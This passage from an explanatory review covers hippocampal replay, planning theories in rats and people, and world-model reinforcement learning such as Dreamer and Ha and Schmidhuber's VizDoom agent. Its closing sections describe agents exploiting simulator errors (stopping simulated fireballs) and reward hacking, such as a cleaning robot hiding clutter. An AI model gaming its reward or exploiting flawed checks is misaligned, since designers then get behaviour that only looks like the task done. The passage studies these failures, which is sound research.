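Unexpected food is both rewarding and surprising, which means many experiments cannot show whether reward or surprise attracts replay. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*. Six rats chose among three arms of a maze that gave sucrose on 75%, 50% and 25% of eligible visits. Once a rat had learned these odds, sucrose in the worst arm was a bigger surprise than the same amount in the best arm. The odds later became 87.5%, 50% and 12.5%, and in the last two of 22 sessions the best and worst arms swapped.

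The researchers fitted a Q-learning model to each rat's choices. They then let the model replay between 1 and 100 past trials after each session, and compared four ways of selecting them:

- at random;
- in proportion to expected reward;
- in proportion to the size of recent prediction errors;
- always from the type of move with the largest recent prediction error.

Only the last policy reliably improved the model's predictions of the rats' choices, and it did so even with a single replay per session. Random and reward-biased replay did not improve them overall. With 100 replays, one of the two error-based policies gave the best result for every rat. None of the policies helped after the researchers shuffled the order of the trials, so the advantage depended on how the rats learned over time.

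Roscow and colleagues also recorded from three other rats, in CA1 and in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. They looked for pairs of cells that reactivated together during ripples after the task. Among pairs with one cell in each region, the most strongly reactivated had fired together as the rat approached the end of an arm, especially an arm where it had good reason to expect sucrose. These pairs seem to represent expected reward. The most strongly reactivated pairs within the striatum had also fired together after a reward in the middling arm, but not after the more expected reward in the best arm, so their activity looks more like a prediction error.

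The modelling and the recordings came from different rats, and pairs of cells are not enough to identify which path a rat replayed. The study also did not test gain times need. Its winning policy used the size of the prediction error, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, so it resembles prioritised sweeping more than gain times need. The results are good evidence that replay favours surprise over reward, but they don't show that rats favour the surprises that would change a choice.

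Ida Momennejad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in people in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*. Their 24 participants played a thief who enters a building, turns left or right into one of two rooms, and chooses where to look for money. After learning the layout, participants revisited only the two rooms. In half of the blocks, the amounts of money had changed so that the other turn at the entrance was better. Participants then chose again at the entrance without having walked the full route since the change.

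Participants had three 30-second rests in the brain scanner while learning the new amounts. The entrance was a picture of a face and the rooms were scenes, or vice versa, so activity typical of the entrance's category during a rest suggested that the participant was reactivating the entrance. In blocks where the best turn had changed, participants with more of this activity were more likely to switch to the better turn (a rank correlation of 0.54). In the other blocks there was no reliable relationship (−0.13).

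Larger brain responses to prediction errors, in regions including the basal ganglia and the cingulate cortex, were associated with more replay at rest and more switching later. Replay and prediction errors both declined from the first rest period to the third. The scans could detect replay of the entrance's category but not of a sequence.

Here too, the researchers ignored the sign of the prediction errors. Some blocks had noisy rewards, which kept surprising participants without changing which turn was best. Replay should be frequent in these blocks if surprise selects what people replay, and rare if gain does. But each participant completed only one noisy block in which the best turn stayed the same, which is too little data for a firm answer.

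### Why people might replay poor choices

Eran Eldar and colleagues recorded people with magnetoencephalography as they learned to move among eight pictures, each worth a certain number of points. Participants who planned flexibly tended to replay the moves they had just made, mostly the poor ones. They were then less likely to make those moves again.

Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, explain this with forgetting. Their simulated learner chooses moves from stored action values. Between trials it uses a world model to correct these values, starting with the correction that has the highest gain. Both the values and the model fade after each trial with feedback:

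Q ← (1 − φ_Q) Q + φ_Q r̄

T ← (1 − φ_T) T + φ_T / 7

Q is a stored action value and r̄ is the average reward so far. T is the model's probability that a move leads to a particular picture. The forgetting rates φ_Q and φ_T lie between 0 and 1. Each move could lead to any of seven other pictures, so T is 1/7 for each of them when the move is completely forgotten.

Someone who usually chooses well has a high average reward, and forgetting pulls the remembered value of a poor move up towards that average. Suppose a good move gives a reward of 10, a poor one gives 2, and the average is 9. If forgetting moves both remembered values halfway to the average, the good move drops only to 9.5 while the poor one rises to 5.5, so the poor move needs the larger correction. The person also relearns the good move's value by making it, but rarely makes the poor one.

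Forgetting in the world model adds to the imbalance. As the model fades, its prediction for every move approaches the average value of all the pictures. This average is low enough to show that a poor move is worse than remembered, but too low to restore the value of a good move.

Antonov and colleagues fitted this learner to each participant's choices. For 20 people, it predicted substantial replay, mostly of poor moves. On average, replay increased their chance of choosing the best move by about 5%. But for two of them, replay did more harm than good. Their world models faded quickly, so some corrections that seemed useful under those models made their choices worse.

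This is the same problem as the false door, except that here forgetting causes the error. Replaying only when the estimated gain is high would not necessarily protect a learner, because the estimate comes from the same faulty model. The researchers found no reliable linear relationship between the gain a participant required before replaying and the benefit of replay. They conclude that replay can be dangerous for people who cannot tell when their model is unreliable.

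The harm occurred in simulations of these two people, and nobody observed it in their brains. The model also treated every picture as equally likely to come up, so it tests gain but not need.

### A rule the brain could calculate

To calculate gain, an agent has to know how a backup would change its choices before deciding whether to perform it. Diekmann and Cheng doubt that a brain could do this. It would have to try out an update for every stored experience, remember how useful each one was, and then replay the best. But learning changes synapses as neurons fire, so the brain would probably alter its network just by trying an update. Mattar and Daw called their own rule unrealistic and intended it to describe efficient replay, without proposing a mechanism. Need is less of a problem because it could come from a learned prediction of which places the animal will soon visit.

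Diekmann and Cheng's alternative does not calculate the benefit of an update at all. After replaying one experience, eₜ, the agent rates every stored experience e as a candidate for the next:

R(e | eₜ) = C(e) × D(e | eₜ) × [1 − I(e)]

C(e) is experience strength. It grows by 1 each time the agent has the experience, and grows further when the agent finds a reward nearby. D(e | eₜ) is similarity, based on how close the two experiences are in the maze, taking walls into account. I(e) is inhibition of return. It jumps to 1 for every experience that starts from the place the agent has just replayed, then shrinks by a tenth with each further step. The agent picks the next experience at random, but is more likely to pick one with a higher rating.

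For example, an experience with a strength of 10 and a similarity of 0.5 has a rating of 5. If the agent replays it, the rating drops to 0 for the next pick. By the following pick, inhibition has fallen to 0.9, so the rating would be 10 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 if the similarity were the same. Inhibition therefore moves replay to other places.

The direction of replay depends on how the agent measures similarity. In the default mode, it compares the places where two experiences start. This produces a mixture of forward and reverse sequences, as well as the shortcuts in Gupta and colleagues' maze. In the reverse mode, the agent looks for experiences that end where the last one started, so replay runs backwards.

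Diekmann and Cheng tested both modes on a linear track, in an open field and in a labyrinth. The reverse mode was nearly as good for learning as replay ordered by gain and need, but the default mode was only slightly better than random replay. Neither mode combined fast learning with the full range of replay seen in rats. Diekmann and Cheng therefore propose that the brain switches between the two, using the reverse mode more after large prediction errors.

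The false door would have less effect under this rule if the animal had never been through it. Strength comes mainly from actual experience, so a path that exists only in the model would have little or none. But a familiar door that someone has since locked would keep its strength until the animal discovered the change. This is again an inference, because Diekmann and Cheng told the simulated agent about new barriers whenever they changed the maze.

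### What would separate the theories

The accounts disagree most clearly about lost rewards. Ambrose and colleagues found that rats produced less reverse replay when the food disappeared, as accounts based on gain predict. Diekmann and Cheng's agent would switch to the reverse mode more often after any large error, including when a reward is smaller than expected, and they acknowledge that this does not match the rats. Prioritised sweeping has the same problem.

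Replay of the path to a shock is less informative. Wu and colleagues' rats had already spent much of their time in the dark half of the track before they were shocked there. In Diekmann and Cheng's simulation, this familiarity was enough to bias replay toward that half.

Their rule, which uses strength and similarity, works better than the gain-and-need model in environments without reward. There, every gain is zero, so the gain-and-need model depends on its artificial minimum, while their rule still generates paths. In an open arena, these simulated paths spread out with exponents between 0.47 and 0.57, close to the random walks that Stella and colleagues found in rats.

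Neither theory easily explains why replay sometimes favours neglected paths, since strength should favour frequent paths and need should favour paths the animal will soon take. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, which fits gain and need. After seeing the outcome, though, they replayed the paths they had visited less in the recent past. Rats short of either food or water shifted their behaviour towards the scarce reward, while their replay shifted towards the other one.

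Forgetting might let the gain account explain the replay of neglected paths, because their values have had longer to fade and correcting them would be more useful. But Wimmer and colleagues suggest that this replay preserves memories. It could also be a side effect of fatigued cells, as in Mallory and colleagues' network, or of the inhibition that suppresses well-practised sequences in CMR-replay.

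A direct test would give an animal two equally large surprises at two junctions it visits equally often. One surprise would make a different turn better, and the other would leave the best turn unchanged. If gain guides replay, the animal should mostly replay the first junction. If surprise or familiarity guides it, the animal should replay both about equally. Mattar and Daw also suggest interrupting particular replay events. Their theory predicts that this would change the animal's later choices at the replayed places, but not elsewhere.

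## Does the brain use replay to choose its next action?

A rat could consult a simulated path just before moving, or it could use the path during rest to revise stored values that will guide later choices. An error does more damage in the second case. If the rat simulates its options at the junction and picks the false door from the gain-and-need example, it finds the door shut within seconds, loses one trip and can correct its model. If it replays the path to the door during rest, value backups spread the error to all the places that lead there. Many stored values are then wrong before the rat has tested any of them, and finding the door shut directly corrects only one.

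Decision-time planning is not always safe either. It can repeat an error that no outcome reveals, such as a shortcut missing from the model, and a single wrong move can kill an animal. It can also pick up errors from background training. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme called plan-until-habit, in which the planner simulates a few steps and uses stored values beyond that. The planner then does not have to simulate every route, but if earlier replay has inflated a stored value at the edge of the simulation, the plan will lead towards it.

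In 2018, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found evidence that replay plays a role in both memory and decision making. The case for its role in decision making has since weakened, at least in rats.

### Replay that leads to the goal

According to *The content of hippocampal “replay”*, the first clear evidence for planning came from Singer and colleagues, whose rats had to alternate between two paths in a maze. Once the rats were choosing correctly more than 85% of the time, forward replay just before the choice depicted the correct path more often than the wrong one.

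Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) made the task harder to solve by habit. Their rats alternated between searching an open arena for food and returning to a goal that reliably had food, whose location changed each day. Most return trips had a combination of start and end points that was new to the rat. When the rat was away from the goal, its replays strongly favoured paths from its current position to the goal.

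Planning would produce these results, but memory could too. A rat that remembers the goal well may replay it often and also walk straight to it, even if the replay doesn't affect where it walks. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials*, replays increasingly ended at the reward location over the course of a session on trials when the rat chose correctly, but not on trials when it made an error. The same bias appeared in rests after the test, when the rat had already made its choice and replay could no longer affect it.

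Wimmer and colleagues found that people replayed future paths more when planning was more useful. Their task had two "worlds", each with two paths of three pictures that ended in a number of points. A trial in either world could begin with one of two pairs of shapes, and both pairs led to the same two paths. When the pair differed from the one a participant had last seen in that world, they had to use their knowledge of the world's structure to apply what they had learned. On these trials, forward replay of that world's paths was stronger, with about 70 milliseconds between pictures, but replay of the other world's paths did not change.

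The increase was similar for the path the participant chose and the one they rejected. That makes sense if people compare their options, but it means the replay did not show which path they would choose. Participants made only one choice per trial, at the start, so they did not strictly need to step through the pictures. The replay may have accompanied planning without contributing to it.

The same recordings also suggest that background replay can help with later decisions. Participants' next choices in the other world followed its estimated values more closely after strong backward replay of that world during feedback. Participants whose replay during feedback most favoured the neglected world showed less forward replay before choosing when the world changed (a correlation of −0.52). This correlation is only suggestive with 24 people, but we would expect it if replay after one trial reduces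 the planning needed on the next.

### A network that learns when to simulate

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how replay could change the next move. In the paper, an artificial neural network represents the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning, and the network's world model represents the hippocampus. In each 20-second episode, the network searches a 4 by 4 grid maze for a hidden goal. Each time it reaches the goal, it restarts from a random square and has to find its way back.

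At every step, the network either moves in one of four directions or performs a rollout. In a rollout, it samples imagined moves from its own policy, and the world model predicts where each one leads. The rollout ends after eight moves, or sooner if it reaches the predicted goal location. The network then receives the imagined moves and a signal showing whether they reached that location.

The researchers did not program any rule for when to use a rollout. The network learned this by the same method as it learned to move. The main part of the learning rule is

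change in θ ∝ ∇ log π(a) × (R − V)

Here θ is the network's connection strengths, π(a) is the probability it gave to the option it chose, R is the reward it collected in the rest of the episode, and V is the reward it had predicted. If the network chooses a rollout and then collects more reward than predicted, rollouts become more likely in similar situations, but they become less likely if the rollout wastes time. A move takes 400 milliseconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout is worthwhile only if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 moves on average.

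After 8 million training episodes, about 30% of the network's steps were rollouts, mostly early in a journey and far from the goal. The network became more likely to take the first move of a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely to take the first move of one that failed. When the researchers forced it to perform extra rollouts before setting off, its routes got shorter as the number of rollouts increased, up to at least 15. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the rollouts' results, so it came mainly from the simulated paths rather than the extra processing time.

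Rollouts in this model change the network's current activity but not its connections, and that activity resets before the next episode. A misleading rollout can therefore make a journey worse without storing a false value, whereas a Dyna backup changes a value that the agent keeps.

The network's fit to human behaviour is modest. Ninety-four people navigated the same kind of maze online, and they tended to pause longer where the network was more likely to perform a rollout (a correlation of 0.19). Distance to the goal alone predicted the pauses better (0.27), and after accounting for distance, the correlation between pause length and the network's rollout probability fell to 0.07.

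Jensen and colleagues also reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of three rats over 37 sessions in a maze with changing barriers. The rats alternated between a "home" well, which stayed in one place for the session, and an "away" well, whose location they did not know in advance. The researchers looked at replays that occurred before a trip home and started at the rat's position. They called a replay successful if it reached home without crossing a barrier.

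The rats' next move matched the first step of a successful replay 62% of the time and that of an unsuccessful one 40% of the time. Before trips to the away well, when the rats could not know which replays were successful, the two rates did not differ reliably. This rules out a general tendency to follow whatever path a replay depicts.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the replay may have changed the rat's choice, or that the rat may already have been likely to take a good route, and this tendency may have produced both the replay and the choice. To address this, they examined stops with at least three replays. Later replays in a stop were more likely to reach home than the first, as they would be if each one improved the rat's policy. The evidence was clear for the third replay (P = 0.009) but weaker for the second (P = 0.068). Part of the increase could also arise if rats were less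 likely to replay again after a replay that reached home. They consider this less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

### Replay that does not predict the choice

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences*, designed a task to make planning easy to detect. Four rats worked in a maze with eight arms, only one of which held a large food reward. A rat had to find that arm by trial and error and keep returning to it. After the rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time for replay.

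On average, the rats replayed the arm they were about to enter less than once per trial, and they did not consistently replay it more than other arms. If replay presents options for the next choice, that arm should appear often. Replay most strongly favoured the arm that had held the reward in the previous block. While the rats searched for a new goal, having held the previous reward roughly doubled an arm's replay rate. The effect lasted through at least two further blocks, even though the rats soon stopped choosing the arm preferentially. They also replayed recently visited arms less often than arms they hadn't visited for several trials.

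The rats were neither more nor less likely to go to the previous goal after replaying it, which is evidence against the idea that they replayed it in order to reject it. Their errors did not follow a shortage of useful replay either. Two rats replayed the upcoming arm more before errors than before correct choices, and the other two showed no difference. A statistical model that used the numbers of replays of the past, future, current-goal and previous-goal arms distinguished correct trials from errors barely better than chance.

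The experiment also suggests another explanation for Pfeiffer and Foster's result. Replay of the current goal increased consistently only after a rat had received about five rewards there. In the open arena, the goal was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had repeatedly been rewarded, so a memory process that favours rewarded places would produce the same replays as planning.

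The experiment on rats short of food or water also suggests that replay doesn't choose the next action. Their replay favoured the reward they wanted less, and this bias was already present before they ran in the maze each day. Again, the rats might have been considering an option before rejecting it, but Gillespie and colleagues note that replay in that experiment had no trial-by-trial relationship with choice. They also cite an experiment by Igata and colleagues in which replay depicted an efficient route well before the rats began to use it reliably. This delay is easier to explain if replay trains behaviour gradually.

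In Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats learned which arms of a maze would give them a shock. Cells whose place fields changed during learning took part in replay more than cells whose fields stayed the same. Most replay happened at the reward site between trials, and the researchers considered it unlikely to underlie route planning. They suggested it helps store the new map.

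*Awake replay*, the 2025 review that found only marginal evidence that replay guides immediate choices, proposes two other roles for replay in awake animals. Replay may train circuits outside the hippocampus on events that are not currently happening, which would improve later behavior, and it may tag memories for priority during sleep. The first role is close to Dyna and would have the same problem when the animal's model is wrong.

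Rats may still plan with replay in some tasks, despite Gillespie and colleagues' result. Their rats were well trained and only had to remember one arm at the end of a familiar path. Widloski and Foster's rats had to find a way around barriers that changed between sessions, where simulating a route could be more useful. The link between replay and the next choice may also depend on the stage of learning. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, researchers changed the amounts of reward on the two sides of a T-maze after rats had settled on a favourite side. Replays at the start of the maze became more predictive in only one of the two periods of relearning.

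### Interrupting and prolonging replay

All the evidence so far is correlational. To find out whether replay affects a choice, researchers have to change the replay.

Jadhav and colleagues (2012) used a computer to detect ripples in awake rats and trigger electrical stimulation that cut the ripples short while the rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. The rats made more errors when choosing the next outer arm, which required remembering the one they had last visited. They did not make more errors when returning to the centre arm, which did not require this memory. Control rats received stimulation shortly after each ripple and learned normally.

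Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) instead prolonged ripples that had begun naturally, using light to activate hippocampal cells they had made light-sensitive. This improved the rats' performance on a maze task that required memory. Triggering ripples at random times did not help.

These experiments are good evidence that awake ripples contribute to memory-guided behaviour. But Jadhav and colleagues interrupted every ripple they detected, whether it depicted the last trip, the next trip or somewhere irrelevant, so the rats might have lost either a plan or the memory of where they had just been. The prolonged ripples recruited additional cells representing either arm of the maze, so the stimulation did not select the correct route. Both experiments also measured learning over many trials, and better learning after each trip would improve later choices even if the rat never used a replay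 to make them.

Researchers have targeted the content of replay more directly during sleep. In *Biasing the content of hippocampal replay during sleep*, rats learned to associate sounds with different parts of a track, and playing a sound as they slept shifted replay towards the associated part. Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) trained rats to find food in two environments. While the rats slept, the researchers decoded hippocampal activity as it happened and disrupted it only when it represented one of the two. The rats later had trouble remembering the food locations in that environment but not in the other. This shows that the content of sleep replay matters for memory, but not whether replay affects decisions made seconds later.

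In the equivalent test for planning, researchers would use a task like Gillespie and colleagues' and interrupt replay of only one arm while the rat waits at the central port. If the rat uses replay to plan, its next choice should change. If replay instead trains stored values, the effect should build up and appear in later choices, including on trials without interruption. Timing the interruption would be difficult because replays are short and the decoder needs part of each one to identify the arm.

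### Hesitation at a junction

Theta sweeps are another candidate for decision-time planning, and they occur closer to the moment of choice. A rat at a difficult junction sometimes stops and looks back and forth between the options before choosing. Psychologists in the 1930s named this behavior vicarious trial and error because they thought the rat was trying out the options in its head. Rats do it often while learning a task and less often as the choice becomes a habit.

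Johnson and Redish (2007) decoded position from place cells as rats paused at a junction in a maze. The decoded position swept ahead of the rat down one arm and then the other. Kuperwajs and colleagues treat these sweeps as part of the evidence that animals simulate possible futures. The sweeps are better timed for planning than most replay, which tends to occur while rats are eating or resting. Each sweep also covers a short distance, so the rat can soon test what it represents.

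Two experiments link hesitation to the brain activity more directly. Papale and colleagues (2016) found that rats hesitated less at the junction when they had produced more ripples at the reward site, and that disrupting ripples made them hesitate more. Rats might therefore make some decisions during replay at the reward site, before they reach the junction. Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019) suppressed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex as rats chose whether to wait for food. The rats hesitated less and had fewer theta sweeps, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps start both. Neither experiment changed which arm a sweep represented, so neither shows that a rat chooses an arm because of what it has just simulated.

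Sweeps alternate between left and right anyway, so a better sign of planning would be a sweep that changes with the goal and predicts the rat's choice when the layout and the rat's posture are the same. Yu and colleagues came closest to showing this when they found sweeps that pointed towards a remembered goal, but their evidence is also correlational.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that replay makes longer plans when an animal stops, and theta sweeps update them as it moves. People may also have more than one process. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe fast sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, and a slower process that takes about 800 milliseconds per step and is probably closer to the conscious experience of thinking ahead. Whether the two have different roles is an open question.

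### Planning as learning and planning as inference

Mattar and Daw, whose theory of gain and need treats replay as a series of value backups, published the review *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is* in 2026. According to a summary of the review, NeuroBriefs' *Planning in the Brain* (2026), they argue that planning is a family of processes that use mental simulation for learning. Simulating options and then choosing one is only one of these processes, and it may not be the most common.

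Replay is another way to plan with a learned world model, and it trains other brain circuits long before a decision. Grid cells may support a third way by representing relationships between distant places, which would let the brain skip intermediate steps instead of simulating each one. A fourth is learning how to plan, as Jensen and colleagues' network does when it learns which situations call for a rollout.

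This view reduces the disagreement over replay, because simulation before a choice and simulation during rest can both be forms of learning. The two still differ in how long an error lasts. If most replay trains other circuits, an error in the world model could affect an animal's behaviour long after the replay that spread it.

The prefrontal cortex might also plan without running through one path after another. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network called a spacetime attractor. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network tends to settle into. In the proposed network, each group of neurons represents being in a particular place at a particular future step. Groups that could belong to the same path excite each other, while groups that conflict, such as those for two places at the same step, inhibit each other.

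In the five-place maze, the network would receive the present position (the start box) and the expected reward in the right arm three steps later. The group for "corridor at step one" fits with the start box, and the group for "junction at step two" fits with both the corridor and the right arm. These groups therefore strengthen each other until the whole route is active at once. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) compares this to how the visual system fills in the hidden part of an object. The researchers also trained ordinary recurrent networks on planning tasks in changing environments, and the networks developed the same kind of solution.

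*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* builds on recordings from mice in which different prefrontal neurons represented different steps of future behaviour, but its predictions about how these neurons connect still need testing in real brains. A reviewer whose comments accompany the paper makes the more basic objection that the network's inputs specify when and where reward will be available, and that working this out may already be most of the planning.

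A spacetime attractor stores its world model in the connections between neurons. If those connections wrongly link the two sides of a closed door, the network will plan a route through the door whenever that route leads to a reward. The animal would discover the mistake as soon as it tried the door, but the network would keep planning the same route until the connections changed or another input ruled the route out.

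## How does an agent come to exploit errors in its own world model?

Training a policy inside a world model is more likely than planning a single route to find the model's errors, because training tries many policies and keeps those that score best. A high score can come from a good policy or from an error in the model, and the score does not show which.

Suppose 100 policies are all worth 10 in the real environment, and the model misjudges each one by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the best-scoring policy will typically appear to be worth about 12.5. Trying more policies raises the top score without making any policy better. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the model is wrong.

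### Training in imagination, step by step

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, an agent with three neural networks: a world model, an actor that serves as the policy, and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow each state. Training repeats four steps.

1. The actor plays in the real environment, without looking ahead, and the agent stores what happens.
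2. An encoder compresses each stored observation, such as an image, into a compact code. The world model learns to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions, as well as the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the observation from the code, which forces the code to keep useful information.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and the reward, and the actor chooses again. This produces an imagined trajectory of 16 steps.
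4. The critic learns to predict the return from each imagined state. The actor makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic expected, and less likely if it led to a lower one.

Sixteen steps cover very little of a task like *Minecraft*, a video game in which an episode can last 36,000 steps. The critic has to account for everything that comes later. To estimate the return, the agent works backwards from the end of the trajectory, where the return is simply the critic's estimate:

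R_t = r_t + γ c_t [(1 − λ) v_t + λ R_{t+1}]

Here r_t is the predicted reward at step t and v_t is the critic's estimate. The term c_t is 0 if the world model predicts that the episode has ended and 1 otherwise. The number λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the trajectory instead of the critic's estimate.

Dreamer 3 uses a discount factor γ of 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of its value. If every step paid the same reward, a 16-step imagined rollout would contribute less than 5% of the estimated return, and the critic would supply the rest. The actor can therefore learn the wrong behavior from an accurate rollout if the critic overrates the final state. The critic also learns mainly from imagined trajectories, with a lower weight on stored real ones.

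New data can correct these errors when the actor goes to a place the model overrates, as Dyna-Q corrected its model at the barrier in Sutton's blocking experiment. Dreamer 3 puts its newest experience into each training batch first and fills the rest with randomly chosen stored experience. Hafner and colleagues found that prioritised replay improved performance, but left it out to keep the implementation simple.

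With a single configuration, Dreamer 3 matched or beat specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. It also found diamonds in *Minecraft* in every training run, without any human examples. Finding diamonds requires a player to obtain a series of 12 items, which takes experienced humans about 20 minutes.

### Learning from recordings alone

A partly trained robot can damage itself or its surroundings, so collecting new data during training isn't always an option. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* recorded by human contractors, without letting it play the game. First the world model learned to predict the video. Then the agent learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards. Finally, the actor and critic trained on rollouts from the world model, which stayed fixed.

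Dreamer 4 played 1,000 test games of an hour each. It obtained a diamond in 0.7% of them and an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29%. Another agent, which started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the players, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 also did better after training in imagination than it did from imitation alone, especially on the hardest items, so the world model was accurate enough for the training to help. But if the policy had learned to rely on an error in the model, no one could have found out before the test.

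Some design choices make such errors less likely. The world model does not receive the agent's task as input, because it might then learn to predict diamonds whenever the task is to get diamonds, whatever the agent does. Half of the training data consisted of sequences in which the player completed a task. The researchers did not use this half to teach the world model the effects of actions, because it could have made the predictions too optimistic.

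A third measure adds a penalty to the actor's training objective for departing from the imitation policy, which keeps the actor close to behaviour that the recordings cover. Other agents use ensembles, short rollouts or pessimism to limit the damage from model errors.

The researchers also had a person play inside the world model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. This shows the model responds sensibly to ordinary play. However, the player was trying to complete the tasks, not looking for mistakes in the simulation, so the test could easily miss errors that an agent would find during training.

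Newer systems also use world models when choosing actions. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduces Agima, in which one model proposes actions, generates images of their outcomes and reasons about these images before the agent acts. Through reinforcement learning, Agima learned to look ahead only when necessary and to compare more alternatives at critical points. Jensen and colleagues' network similarly learned when a rollout was worth the time. A misleading image could still make Agima choose the wrong action.

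### Monsters that never fire

The best-known demonstration of model exploitation predates these systems. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*. The agent stands in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs at it. It scores a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100, which is about a minute of play according to the preprint of the same work, *World Models* (2018).

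An agent first played 10,000 games at random to collect data. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy, a small controller with 1,088 adjustable parameters, moved the agent left or right or kept it still. The controller trained only in simulated games, never in the real one. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 versions of it at a time in 16 games each and favoured those that survived longest.

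In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some simulated games. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. This doesn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that a policy like this usually works by visiting states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. The controller could also read the predictive network's internal memory, which made it easier to find ways to manipulate the simulation. Dreamer's actor also reads its world model's internal state.

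Ha and Schmidhuber tried to prevent this by making the simulation more random. Their model predicts several possible outcomes for the next frame, each with a probability and some spread around it, and the simulation draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature (τ) increases the spread and gives unlikely outcomes a greater chance of being drawn.

When the model samples one of several outcomes, a temperature of τ raises the odds to the power 1/τ. Suppose the model's odds are 9 to 1 against a monster firing at the next step. The monster fires 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 13% at 1.15 and about 16% at 1.30. At 0.10, the odds against it firing become 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

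| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters did not fire, whatever the agent did. Almost any policy would survive to the end, so training did not favour policies that could dodge. The agent scored 193 in the real game, slightly less than a random policy's 210. In the early experiments, the agent had used particular movements to stop the fireballs, whereas here no such movements were needed. In both cases, the policy scored well in the simulation only because the model was wrong.

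At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs were harder to predict, so a trick that relied on the model's exact response was less likely to work. The real game was easier than the simulation, and the agent scored 1,092 there. That was above the 750 threshold for solving the task and the previous best of 820 on the public leaderboard.

Too much randomness is also harmful, because the simulated agent sometimes dies through bad luck, which makes good policies harder to distinguish from poor ones during training. At 1.30 the real score dropped to 753, although it also varied less from game to game (a standard deviation of 139, compared with 556 at 1.15).

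Raising the temperature adds noise everywhere, including where the model is already accurate. The best temperature also can't be chosen from scores in the model alone, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best only by testing the agents in the real game, and an agent trained on recordings alone has to do without such tests.

### Prediction error, compounding error and reward hacking

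Every learned world model makes prediction errors, and many of these errors are harmless. Ha and Schmidhuber's model could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room, but the agent still learned to dodge their fireballs.

Errors can compound over a rollout because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, 85% of its rollouts will still be correct after 16 steps, but only 37% after 100. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding error among the field's persistent challenges. For example, when a human player placed a few blocks in Oasis, an earlier *Minecraft* model, the model soon filled the scene with large structures that nobody had built. The player was not trying to cause this, so errors can compound even if nothing is searching for them.

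An agent exploits errors in its world model only if its policy benefits from them. A small error can compound over a rollout until the model predicts a large reward that does not exist, but a single wrong prediction is enough if it leads directly to such a reward.

In reward hacking, the agent does get the reward, but through behaviour its designers did not want. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 cases of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, many of which satisfy an objective in an unintended way. They give the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The robot could do this even with a perfect world model, and improving an imperfect one would only make the robot better at hiding things.

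An agent like Dreamer can have problems with both model exploitation and reward hacking, because its world model includes a reward predictor. The policy can exploit the model if the predictor gives a reward where the environment gives none. If the environment itself rewards something the designers did not intend, the policy can hack the reward, and more accurate predictions will not prevent it.

### When the model and the world rank policies differently

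*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition based on how two models rank policies. Let T be the real environment's transition probabilities and T′ the model's. J_T(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect in the real environment, and J_T′(π) is what it can expect in the model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

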